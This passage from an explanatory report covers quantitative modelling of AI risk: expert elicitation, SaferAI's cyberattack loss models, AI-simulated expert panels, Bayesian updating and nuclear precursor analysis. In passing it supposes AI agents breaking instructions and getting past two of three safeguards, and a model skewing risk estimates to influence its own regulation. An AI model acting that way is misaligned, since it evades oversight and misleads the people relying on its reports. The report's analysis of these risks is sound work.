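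If the expert instead gave the probability of the reports, one can check it by comparing the expert's direct forecast of Q1 with the chance of a yes that the tables imply, which is 28.5% in the invented network. Numbers can pass both checks and still be badly wrong.

### The IDEA protocol

People who can give good estimates are hard to find. Jackson and colleagues note that few experts know both AI and the relevant domain, and that it is unclear whether superforecasters could replace them on technical questions, such as how much an AI system's skill helps with one step of a cyberattack. In SaferAI's cyber study, cybersecurity specialists gave the estimates and superforecasters led the discussion.

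The study followed the IDEA protocol, a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates in rounds and can revise them after learning what the others think. Murray and colleagues describe its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the risk model and background material, makes a first set of estimates alone, and writes down the reasons.
2. Discuss: the organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of the largest disagreements. They summarise the group's view with medians, which a single extreme answer can't distort much.
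3. Estimate: each expert gives a second set of estimates. Nobody has to agree with the group or change their mind.
4. Aggregate: the organisers combine the second set and invite comments on the result.

For each number, the experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and their best guess, and then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies in their range. People asked for a range at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%, tend to make it too narrow. Letting the experts choose the range before stating their confidence is meant to reduce this error.

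The range expresses uncertainty about an average. An expert who says that 20% to 40% of attacks succeed means that the overall success rate could be anywhere in that range, not that some victims are easier to attack than others. Experts can easily confuse the two, so the organisers need to explain the difference beforehand.

### SaferAI's cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, contains nine models, each of one type of attack. They all calculate expected annual losses in the same way:

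losses = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

For example, if 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs $500,000, annual losses are $10 million. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, annual losses would more than double, to $20.7 million.

The chance of success is itself the product of the probabilities of completing each step of the attack, given that the attacker has completed the step before. The team chose the steps from 14 broad categories, such as gaining initial access to a network, in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Small improvements at each step also compound. If an attack has six steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 70% to 75%, the chance of overall success rises from 12% to 18%.

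The team first estimated every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using data mostly from before criminals widely adopted it. These data are poor because attackers reveal little about their failures and victims often hide successful attacks. One cybersecurity expert reviewed each model. To test whether such a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, changed the written reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. He objected to all three, though not always strongly. For example, he called a probability that the team had raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer without the warning might have accepted the 85%.

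The next step was to estimate how AI changes each factor. The experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from each of the two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. For each task, they imagined an AI system that reliably solves it and everything easier but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimated the value of the factor if attackers had unrestricted access to that system. Because they were estimating the node given the proxy, the experts had to judge for themselves what else such a system could do.

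The human experts worked on a model of ransomware attacks on small firms. It has ten factors that needed estimates, with five tasks for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates, each consisting of four numbers and a written reason, and then go through them all again after the discussion. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. To save work, the team had already left out steps that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI, since AI can't improve those much. Even so, Murray and colleagues say one model can require up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills.

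The nine experts' answers show how difficult the task was. One apparently ignored the figure supplied and gave an estimate a third of the value without AI. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI capability. The team also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range had a mean of 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI system became more capable.

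### From ranges to total losses

A person's best guess is usually the value they find most likely, which is the mode of their distribution. Multiplying modes gives a number with no clear meaning, so the team first fitted a curve to each expert's best guess, range and confidence.

For probabilities, the curve is a *beta distribution*, which always lies between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape. When both are above 1:

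peak = (α − 1) / (α + β − 2), mean = α / (α + β).

With α = 2 and β = 8, the peak is at 12.5% but the mean is 20%, because the curve has a long tail towards higher values.

Quantities such as the damage per attack have no natural upper limit, so the team used the *PERT distribution*, a beta distribution stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b. If the peak is m, then:

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

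The fitting procedure sets a and b to match the expert's range. The width of that range can affect the mean more than the most likely value does. Suppose the damage per attack without AI has a most likely value of $500,000, a minimum of $100,000 and a maximum of $5 million, which gives a mean of about $1.2 million. For damage with AI, an estimator then gives a most likely value of $600,000 but a range of only $300,000 to $900,000. The new mean is $600,000, so the model would show AI cutting the damage in half even though the estimator thinks AI would raise it.

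To combine the curves, the team used *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws random values many times and records the results. For each draw, the program picks one expert at random, takes a value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculates the losses. Each draw therefore uses only one expert's views, whereas the MTAIR model described earlier can combine one expert's pessimism with another's optimism.

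Sampling one expert at a time also lets the most worried expert dominate the mean. If eight experts expect losses to double and the ninth expects them to rise fiftyfold, the mean increase is 7.3-fold, which none of them expects. In the real results, the human experts' mean was similarly above the middle half of the simulated losses. It is therefore worth checking the median and each expert's total as well as the mean when using such a model.

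The simulation still leaves out some connections. Murray and colleagues point out that more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it succeeded more often, but the model doesn't link the two. Asking the experts directly for the total losses would also be useful, because a large gap between their answers and the model's would suggest that something important is missing. The method probably underestimates rare disasters, since the experts give ranges for an average, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme events separately.

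### What the models indicated

The human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, and the team used AI-simulated experts for the other eight. The table compares expected losses when attackers have the best AI systems of late 2025 with losses when they have no useful AI. Skill ranges from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the top-priority operations of the most capable states).

| Attackers' skill | Scenario | Expected losses with AI |
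|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | Higher, with the largest increase |
| 2 | Data theft | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing login details to sell | Higher |
| 3 | Denial of service | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small firms | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against large firms | Lower |
| 4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage | Lower |

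Losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The fall is probably partly an artefact, because the AI-simulated experts tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the ones for a world without AI, which lowers the mean as described above. But they also gave a reason for a real fall, arguing that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

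Expected losses are higher still when both benchmark scores are at their maximum. AI systems have since saturated Cybench, so factors that depend on it can't rise further in the models, even if AI keeps improving.

The results don't suggest that AI consistently helps amateurs more than experts, or the reverse. None of the four factors drove the increase across all scenarios. Because the factors multiply, the team used logarithms to measure each factor's share of the increase. For example, if AI doubles the number of attackers and multiplies the chance of success by 1.5, losses triple, and the attackers' share of the increase is log 2 / log 3, or 63%. Among the 14 categories of attack steps, initial access, execution and impact gained most overall, but this varied a lot between scenarios.

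The team warns readers not to use the exact numbers for decisions, and says the results are more useful for comparisons, such as which risks to address first. But the comparisons can also be wrong if AI-simulated experts underestimate quantities more than probabilities. The models would then understate AI's effect on the number of attackers relative to its effect on their success, and defenders might prepare for better attacks when they should be preparing for more of them.

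### AI-simulated experts

SaferAI used AI to produce estimates because the nine risk models need thousands of them. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five "personas", descriptions of imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Using each persona, Claude analysed a benchmark task, worked out how an AI system that could solve it might help an attacker, proposed a range, criticised its own reasoning and gave a final estimate. A second round didn't improve the estimates much, so the team used only one round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

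For ransomware against small firms, the team compared the AI's estimates with those of the nine human experts. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The model multiplies these quantities, so if the AI's estimates of the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage were each 70% lower than the humans', the total would be 97% lower. In the full model, the increase in risk calculated from the human estimates could be more than ten times the increase calculated from the AI's. Nobody knows the true increase, and nine volunteers may not be typical of experts in the field, so this doesn't show that the AI was wrong. But switching from one panel to the other changes the risk estimate more than most of the differences the models were built to measure.

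The AI sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one. This is inconsistent, because under the instructions any AI system that could solve the harder task could also solve the easier ones. The estimates may have depended more on whether a task resembled the attack than on its difficulty, or SaferAI may have ranked the tasks in the wrong order. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers. A modeller could easily check for such reversals and ask again whenever one appears.

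The AI-simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the humans did. The humans became less certain as the imagined AI systems became more capable, but the AI's uncertainty showed no such pattern. Estimates for systems that don't exist yet should presumably be less certain than estimates for existing ones, so this is a reason to distrust the AI's ranges in particular.

### Newer tests

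In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026; Fritz also co-authored the SaferAI study) tested AI panels on questions with known answers. They withheld an AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and had five personas estimate it from the other scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between the estimates and the true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 across three benchmarks. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score.

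This is a much easier problem than estimating how many criminals will use AI. The panel can use a table of similar results and prior information about the named agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation disappeared on two benchmarks and fell by more than half on the third. They reasonably take this as a sign that the panels respond to relevant evidence, but it also means that the panels may do poorly where little evidence exists.

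Even on this easier problem, the panels' ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A modeller who fitted curves to such ranges as though they were 90% intervals would make the model look far more certain than it should.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with their own AI panels, which again came close to the humans on probabilities. The panels' estimates of the ransom were much too low at first. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The question was about the amount when a victim pays, but the panels' stated reasons showed that four of the five personas in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, and Claude Opus 4.1 gave up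 to 1.7 times the human figure. Unclear wording may therefore explain some of the gap between humans and AI in SaferAI's original study.

Claude Opus 4.1 also expected more uplift than GPT-5.1 in the number of attackers and their attempts, so it isn't safe to generalise that AI is more conservative than humans. The choice of AI model affected the estimates more than the choice of persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen a summary of each other's views, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel of five experts, and SaferAI would probably have learned more by using several models.

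Agreement with human experts is also an uncertain standard, because human panels can disagree. In an earlier SaferAI study on the chance that criminals with AI could develop working malware, two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel, so it must have been much further from the other.

AI panels have matched human experts less closely in other fields. When asked how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2050 under strong warming, the AI panels gave medians of roughly 65 mm, about half the human experts' 120 mm. Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 newer measurements of the ice sheets, which lowered its estimates by 11% to 28%, depending on the year and scenario. Updating a study this way costs less than reconvening a human panel, but the new evidence moved the AI further from the human experts, and nobody will know for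 decades whose estimates were closer to the actual rise.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) reached a more negative conclusion. The researchers surveyed six professionals who monitor organisations' networks for attacks, and had six AI models answer as if they were those people. The AI answers were consistent but differed systematically from the humans' answers. They stayed closer to the middle of each scale and showed less variety of opinion. The researchers consider AI useful for trying out a survey but not for replacing the experts. The study was small, used older models such as GPT-4o, and asked about workplace practices, not probabilities. Still, SaferAI also found that AI answers vary too little.

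### When the estimator is also the subject

Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem with using AI models to estimate the risk from AI. If a model underestimates what systems like itself can do, its risk estimates will be too low. Adding personas won't help, and using models from other companies may not help much, because they learn from much of the same text. If that text contains few reports of AI-assisted attacks, every model might predict too few attacks.

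A more capable model might also infer that its answers could affect how people regulate or restrict AI, and skew them accordingly. Neither SaferAI nor Lorenz and Fritz report any sign of this. It would be hard to detect, because a sincere low estimate for a rare event looks much like a skewed one. A partial test would be to ask the model about the same attack twice, describing the attacker's assistant as an AI in one version and as an equally skilled human in the other. An unexplained difference between the answers could indicate skewing.

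Some officials may also distrust AI estimates even if they prove accurate, and Jackson and colleagues suggest combining them with human oversight. The ransom example shows one good way to divide the work. An AI panel can go through every question first, at little cost, and its written reasons can expose unclear wording before any human expert spends time on it. The modeller can then see which estimates affect the total most and which vary between AI models. In SaferAI's study, human experts would have been most useful for the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage, where the two kinds of panel differed most. Asking about only those three factors would have required 15 estimates from each expert instead of 50, and more of the 43 people approached might have agreed to take part.

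## Updating the network as evidence arrives

Once the invented network's tables are filled in, we can use the answer to Q1 to update its estimate of the $10 billion incident. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to decide exactly what someone has observed and whether earlier evidence already covered it.

### From one answer to the top outcome

Suppose it is July 2027 and Q1 has resolved yes, so at least three of the five developers have reported serious unauthorised actions by their agents. The prior odds of M, that agents often break instructions, were 0.30 to 0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 1.714, which is a probability of 0.632. The other two nodes follow from the same weighted averages as before:

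P(S) = 0.632 × 0.40 + 0.368 × 0.05 = 0.271

P(H) = 0.271 × 0.15 + 0.729 × 0.01 = 0.0479.

If Q1 resolves no, the likelihood ratio is 0.47 and the same steps lead to lower figures.

| Node | Before | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| M: agents often break instructions | 0.300 | 0.632 | 0.168 |
| S: serious incident by the end of 2028 | 0.155 | 0.271 | 0.109 |
| H: $10 billion incident by the end of 2030 | 3.17% | 4.79% | 2.52% |

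A yes resolution multiplies the odds of M by 4, the odds of S by 2 and the odds of H by 1.5. The evidence gets weaker at each arrow because M is neither necessary nor sufficient for S, and S is neither necessary nor sufficient for H. If one distant proxy appears to change the probability of the top outcome a lot, the modeller should check the arithmetic before reporting the result.

In this network there is a shortcut, because M affects H only through S:

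P(H) = 0.017 + 0.049 × P(M).

The effect of evidence also depends on which node it concerns. If the serious incident happens, the probability of H rises to 15%, far higher than any answer to Q1 could raise it. The incident also raises the probability of M to 77%, but this has no further effect on H. The diagram has no arrow from M to H, so once S is known, learning about M cannot change the 15%. A team that raised its estimate of H after the incident, and again after the developers' reports, would contradict its own diagram.

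### When the answer is unclear

Real questions sometimes stay unresolved for months. Suppose two developers have clearly reported serious incidents and a third has reported one that may or may not have cost $100,000. The three fallback resolvers haven't voted yet, and the modeller is 80% sure they will say yes. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, averages the two possible updates according to that confidence:

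new P(M) = 0.80 × 0.632 + 0.20 × 0.168 = 0.539.

The probability of H is then 4.34%.

The 80% must be the modeller's overall probability of a yes, which is easy to confuse with the reliability of a source. Suppose a newspaper says that Q1 will resolve yes, and the newspaper is right 80% of the time, whether such questions resolve yes or no. The network's probability of a yes was 28.5% before the report, so by Bayes' rule the report raises it to 61%, not 80%. The probability of M should then be 0.453.

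Jeffrey's rule also assumes that whatever made the modeller 80% sure is evidence about M only through Q1. A leaked memo about how often the third developer's agents misbehave would violate this assumption, because it would also be direct evidence about M.

The 0.539 is a temporary figure. If the resolvers vote yes, the modeller should go back to the original 30% and apply the full ratio of 4, which gives 0.632. Applying the ratio to 0.539 instead would count the same three reports twice and give 0.824.

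### When nothing happens

A forecaster can learn from a question before its deadline. If the event could have happened by now and hasn't, its absence is already some evidence.

The simplest assumption is that the event is equally likely to happen at any time during the period, given that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of getting through half the period without it is then the square root of the chance of getting through the whole period. For Q1, the half-period chance is √0.40, or 63%, if M is true and √0.85, or 92%, if M is false. If the event doesn't happen in the first half, the likelihood ratio is 0.69, which lowers the probability of M from 0.30 to 0.227 and the probability of H to 2.81%. The forecast of Q1 should then fall from 28.5% to about 14%, since only half the period is left and M now looks less likely.

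A constant rate is a poor assumption for Q1, though, because three separate developers have to report before it resolves. Suppose that each developer reports independently and at its own constant rate, set so that the chance of a yes by the deadline is still 60% if M is true and 15% if it is false. Knowing only that Q1 hasn't resolved by halfway would lower M to 26%. But the modeller can also see how many developers have reported so far:

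| Developers that have reported by halfway | Probability of M |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| One | 26% |
| Two | 49% |

After two reports, the question is still open, but the probability of M has risen by more than half. For a question with a threshold, it is therefore better to update on the running count than on whether the question has resolved.

Silence is evidence only to the extent that someone would have noticed the event and reported it by now, so timing can also make silence almost worthless. If the developers publish most of their incident reports in June, so that only a tenth of the chance of a yes falls in the first half of the period, a quiet first half lowers M only to 29%.

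### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose another question, Q3, asks whether a public database will list at least 50 serious incidents involving AI agents by the same deadline. The chance of a yes is 60% if M is true and 20% if it is false, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the database and the developers' reports are independent given M, yes answers to both questions have a combined likelihood ratio of 12. The probability of M then becomes 83.7%, and the probability of H becomes 5.8%.

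But the database's maintainers may get most of their entries from the developers' own incident pages. If so, once Q1 has resolved yes, the database will probably reach 50 whether or not M is true. If the chance of reaching 50 is 90% when M is true and 75% when it is false, the second yes has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. The probability of M then rises from 0.632 to 0.673, and that of H rises to 5.0%.

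The ratio of 3 is correct for someone who has seen only the database, and 1.2 is correct for someone who already knows about Q1. It is a mistake to use a ratio estimated for the first situation in the second, and even small mistakes of this kind compound quickly. If a modeller treats ten news stories about one incident as independent and gives each a modest ratio of 1.5, the odds of M rise 58-fold and its probability goes from 30% to 96%.

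The simplest remedy is to ask for the second ratio given the first result. The modeller asks an expert, "Three developers have already reported. How likely is the database to reach 50 if M is true, and how likely if it is false?" This adds an arrow from Q1 to Q3 in the diagram. The method works well for two or three proxies, but ten would require far too many questions.

When there are many proxies, it is easier to add a node for their shared source. In the example, this node could represent whether news of many serious incidents is circulating, with a probability of 65% if M is true and 12% if it is false. Q1, the database and any number of newspapers would then depend on this node instead of directly on M. Even being certain that the news is circulating gives a likelihood ratio of only 5.4, so these proxies together can't raise the probability of M above 70%, however many there are.

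### Updating against the arrows in the SaferAI models

Updating M on Q1 requires the chance of a yes both if M is true and if M is false. SaferAI's nine cyberattack models include only half of the corresponding numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* explains that the estimates for each step cover only attackers who completed the step before. Estimates for attackers who failed the step before would not change the total, because an attack in these models needs every step.

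Leaving out the probability of each step when the previous one fails saves a lot of work, but it means that nobody can reason from one observed step to another. Suppose attackers break into a company's network 50% of the time and, when they succeed, spread through it 40% of the time. The chance of both is 20%, which is all the model needs. Now an investigator finds an intruder spreading through a network and wants to know whether the break-in worked as modelled or the intruder got in some other way, such as with a password bought from an insider. The chance that the break-in worked is 67% if attackers whose break-in fails still spread 20% of the time, and 100% if they never do. The model doesn't include that rate, so it can't be used to choose between these answers, and the SaferAI team says that it "cannot be used for arbitrary inference".

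The model still works in the forward direction, from benchmark scores to expected losses, but multiplying the step probabilities is correct only if the experts took "the previous step succeeded" to mean that all the earlier steps had succeeded too. Anyone who wants to use the models to monitor risk from reports of real attacks would first have to go back to the experts for the missing probabilities.

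### When to change the model instead

Sometimes a surprising result means that the model is wrong. Suppose all five developers report serious incidents in the first week of January, and the tables give this a 0.4% chance if M is true and a 0.1% chance if it is false. The ratio is 4, so the calculation gives M a probability of 63%, the same as after an ordinary yes. But under the model, this result had a chance of less than 0.2% overall. If the modeller previously thought there was a 5% chance that the model was missing something important, and such a week would have had a 20% chance in that case, the probability that something is missing should now be 85%. The modeller should find out what is missing before using the 63%.

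*Learning from Trending, Precursor Analysis, and System Failures*, from Idaho National Laboratory, describes how an early sign of a major accident can reveal either a cause that nobody had recognised or a known cause that is more likely than people had assumed. The diagram needs a new node or arrow in the first case, while only the numbers in a table need to change in the second.

How far to change a probability depends on how much evidence was behind it. For example, suppose the 15% chance of a yes on Q1 if M is false comes from experience equivalent to 20 similar periods, three of which ended in a yes. If audits later establish that agents rarely broke instructions, but Q1 resolved yes anyway, the record becomes four out of 21, or 19%. If the 15% was a guess based on the equivalent of only about two periods, the same result would raise it to 43%. (This updates the beta distribution from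 the previous section, with α counting the yeses and β the noes.) It therefore helps to record, when experts first give a probability, roughly how many cases of experience they think it reflects.

Without the audits, nobody could tell whether M was true or the table was wrong. One surprising answer should usually change the node's probability, but several in a row are a reason to doubt the table.

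A common reason to redraw a diagram is that criminals have changed how they work. Two of SaferAI's models cover ransomware gangs that encrypt a victim's files and also steal copies. SaferAI notes that one well-known gang, Clop, used to do both but increasingly only steals. A model that still requires encryption will underestimate such a gang's chance of success. Jackson and colleagues describe a larger change. In early 2025 a criminal with limited skills directed an AI agent in attacks on 17 organisations. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. If a model assumes that every attack needs a skilled person's time, raising the success rates won't fix it, because that time no longer limits the number of attacks.

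The evidence needed for a causal link may be available for years before anyone adds the link to the network. Relief valves had stuck open at nuclear plants before the accident at Three Mile Island, but without a link to operator error, this looked like just a maintenance problem. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors (2004)* points out that few engineers, if any, would have believed that operators could fail to recognise the symptoms, or would reduce the flow of water when the reactor had too little.

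### A condition that came true early

A conditional forecast states in advance how someone will update if the condition is met. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028. One capability that raised the median expert's estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% was matching a top team of virologists, by early 2026, on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 5 for such a result.

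The median respondent didn't expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 already did. AI had probably also reached a second threshold from the study, on long-form questions about creating biological threats.

AI systems had overtaken individual virologists even earlier, in February 2024, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The public had access to such systems for many months before the test could confirm this, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. During those months, the lack of reports that AI had beaten virologists was not evidence that it hadn't, because nobody had finished the test.

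The experts' answers commit them to a current risk of 1.5% if they have learned nothing else relevant, but they probably have. Someone who expects a result in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it in 2026 may picture a world where AI is years ahead of schedule in every part of biology. But the real result might only mean that the test was easier than it looked. A conditional forecast combines these possibilities in one number, and the forecaster has to separate them once the result is in.

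The study's figures are for one capability at a time, so it would also be a mistake to apply the fivefold increase twice, even though AI has probably reached two thresholds. Doing so would bring the risk to about 7%. An AI system that does well on one biology test was already likely to do well on another, so the second result adds much less than the first.

The early result is strong evidence that these forecasters' timelines were too slow, and a reason to expect other capabilities in the study sooner than they forecast. It is weaker evidence about whether 1.5% was a good estimate of the danger, because predicting AI progress and predicting epidemics require different knowledge.

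### Testing novices in a laboratory

A later study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, recorded how forecasters changed their minds about the same kind of risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the results of a laboratory trial came out, and 65 of them again afterwards. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models from mid-2025, some of which ran without their biosecurity safeguards. The novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

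| | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only who completed all three tasks | 12% | 6.6% |
| Novices with the internet and AI who did so | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups, about five people against four, was not statistically significant. After seeing the result, 26 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

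These forecasters began at 0.3% several months after o3 had matched the virologists, the same figure the earlier experts gave without that result. The comparison shows no sign of a fivefold increase, but it isn't a clean test of whether people make the updates they predict. The groups were different, the newer question also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion of damage, and some respondents may not have known about o3.

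The trial measures something closer to the harm than the virology test does, because a novice who gets excellent advice may still fail in the lab. In the invented network, learning S makes Q1 irrelevant to H. The trial doesn't settle its node completely, but the test score should count for much less once the trial's result is known. The 0.2% remains uncertain, though, because the trial had few successes in either group and tested models that newer ones have since overtaken. The forecasters had also seen each other's estimates before they answered again, so the trial may not explain the whole change.

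Parry and colleagues also asked about future trials. If a trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. If half of novices succeeded, it would be 1.3%. The forecasters didn't expect either result soon. They predicted that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. These forecasters had just overestimated AI in the laboratory, whereas the earlier group had underestimated it on the virology test, so it is hard to say in which direction to correct their forecasts.

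### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been updating risk models on real events for longer than anyone in AI. It followed advice from the Lewis review of the reactor study and started its accident precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A *precursor* is an event that could have led to reactor core damage if other things had also gone wrong.

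The law requires plants to report such events. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 165 reports issued in 2024. An initial screening eliminated 141, and analysts looked at the other 24 more closely. Nine were precursors, and an inspection finding without an event report brought the total to ten.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes two kinds of score. If an event occurs, such as a plant losing its outside power supply, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that event and any equipment failures that came with it. If equipment was broken but nothing else happened, they calculate how much the fault added to the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.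 Several faults found at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002, including cracks and corrosion, led to a score of six in a thousand.

To calculate a score, analysts enter the failures into a model of that plant. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2020) explains that they change the model first if it can't represent what happened, and that lessons from these analyses go into later versions. Because the models already allow for some equipment being out of service for maintenance, an analyst who enters an actual maintenance outage also has to avoid counting it twice.

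Overlapping faults need a joint analysis. Suppose a backup generator fails its monthly test and turns out to have been inoperable since the previous test. If the other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, the plant had no working backup for those five days, and scoring the two outages separately would not account for this.

A single failure can also be evidence about equipment that hasn't failed. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, gives the example of a plant with three diesel generators, any one of which is enough. Each has a 2.7% chance of failing while running. The chance of losing all three through failures that include a shared cause is normally about one in 9,500. Once one generator has failed, the chance of losing the other two in this way rises to about one in 255, because they may have the same problem,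 such as a bad part or poor maintenance.

The handbook tells analysts to leave this figure unchanged even if the other two generators later pass a test. Under this "failure memory approach", analysts count failed equipment as failed but give equipment that worked its usual chance of failing. If they treated its success as certain, every near miss would score zero, since by definition something worked in the end. The approach makes sense for measuring how close an event came to an accident. It would be a mistake to treat the score as the plant's current risk, because an ordinary update would also count the passed test as evidence, even if weak.

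Adding up the scores measures risk very differently from counting events. Hunter reports that the programme found 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and that two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. Q1 only counts events, so three incidents that each cost $100,000 would give the same answer as three that each nearly cost $10 billion.

The programme's first results also differed sharply from the reactor study's. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, says that the analysts reviewed about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. From these they estimated 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, 46 times the study's figure for a core melt, although severe damage doesn't always mean a melt. The estimate for 1980–81 was 0.16 per thousand. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked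 failures, but warns against inferring overall trends from the programme's reports, because the selection rules and models kept changing. A monitoring project that expects to improve its model should therefore keep the old evidence and rescore it with each new version.

AI developers could score near misses in the same way. Suppose an agent gets past two of a company's three safeguards, and the third, which fails 10% of the time, stops it. No serious incident has happened, so nothing changes at S, but a precursor analysis would give the event a 10% chance of having become one. With ten such events in a year, the chance that at least one would have become a serious incident is 65%. It is higher if the safeguards share a weakness that the first two failures revealed. The main obstacle is getting the reports. Sattison explains that nuclear plants almost always comply with reporting requirements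 because the NRC has inspectors permanently on site and the penalties are severe, whereas Q1 depends on what the five developers decide to publish.

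## Keeping forecasts current with panels, markets and AI forecasters

A question such as Q1 can stay open for months, and the forecast of its answer may change every week. Keeping a network current means updating that forecast and all the others linked to it. The invented network has only seven probabilities in its tables, but a real one can have hundreds. If different people forecast the linked questions on different dates, their forecasts soon become inconsistent.

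### A check on linked forecasts

The weighted-average rule catches many of these contradictions. Under this rule, the forecast of the top outcome, U, must equal the average of the forecasts of U if an event c happens and if it doesn't, weighted by the probability of each case.

In the invented network, H, the $10 billion incident, has a probability of 4.79% if Q1 resolves yes and 2.52% if it resolves no. Suppose that in March 2027 bad news leads forecasters to raise Q1 from 28.5% to 50%, but nobody revisits H. The average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the new Q1 forecast, is 3.66%, while the published forecast of H is still 3.17%. It's easy to guess which number is out of date in this example, but it won't be when several people are updating dozens of questions.

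The check needs precise forecasts. The two conditional forecasts of H are only 2.27 percentage points apart, so an error of half a point in the overall forecast could hide a change of 22 points in Q1.

It can also fail when applied to a group. Suppose three experts all give c a 50% chance. The first thinks U has a 10% chance if c happens and none otherwise, the second thinks the reverse, and the third thinks U is impossible. Their overall forecasts of U are 5%, 5% and zero. Each expert is consistent, but the group's median forecasts of U are zero if c happens, zero if it doesn't, and 5% overall. A project that publishes medians should therefore check each person's answers before combining them.

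### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in successive waves. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. Respondents also answered it assuming that AI progress by 2030 is slow (AI is a capable assistant) or rapid (AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks). The table gives the median expert's answers. The answers given without an assumption about AI progress appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

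| Assumption about AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute sums this up as a roughly fivefold increase in risk from slow to rapid progress. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold.

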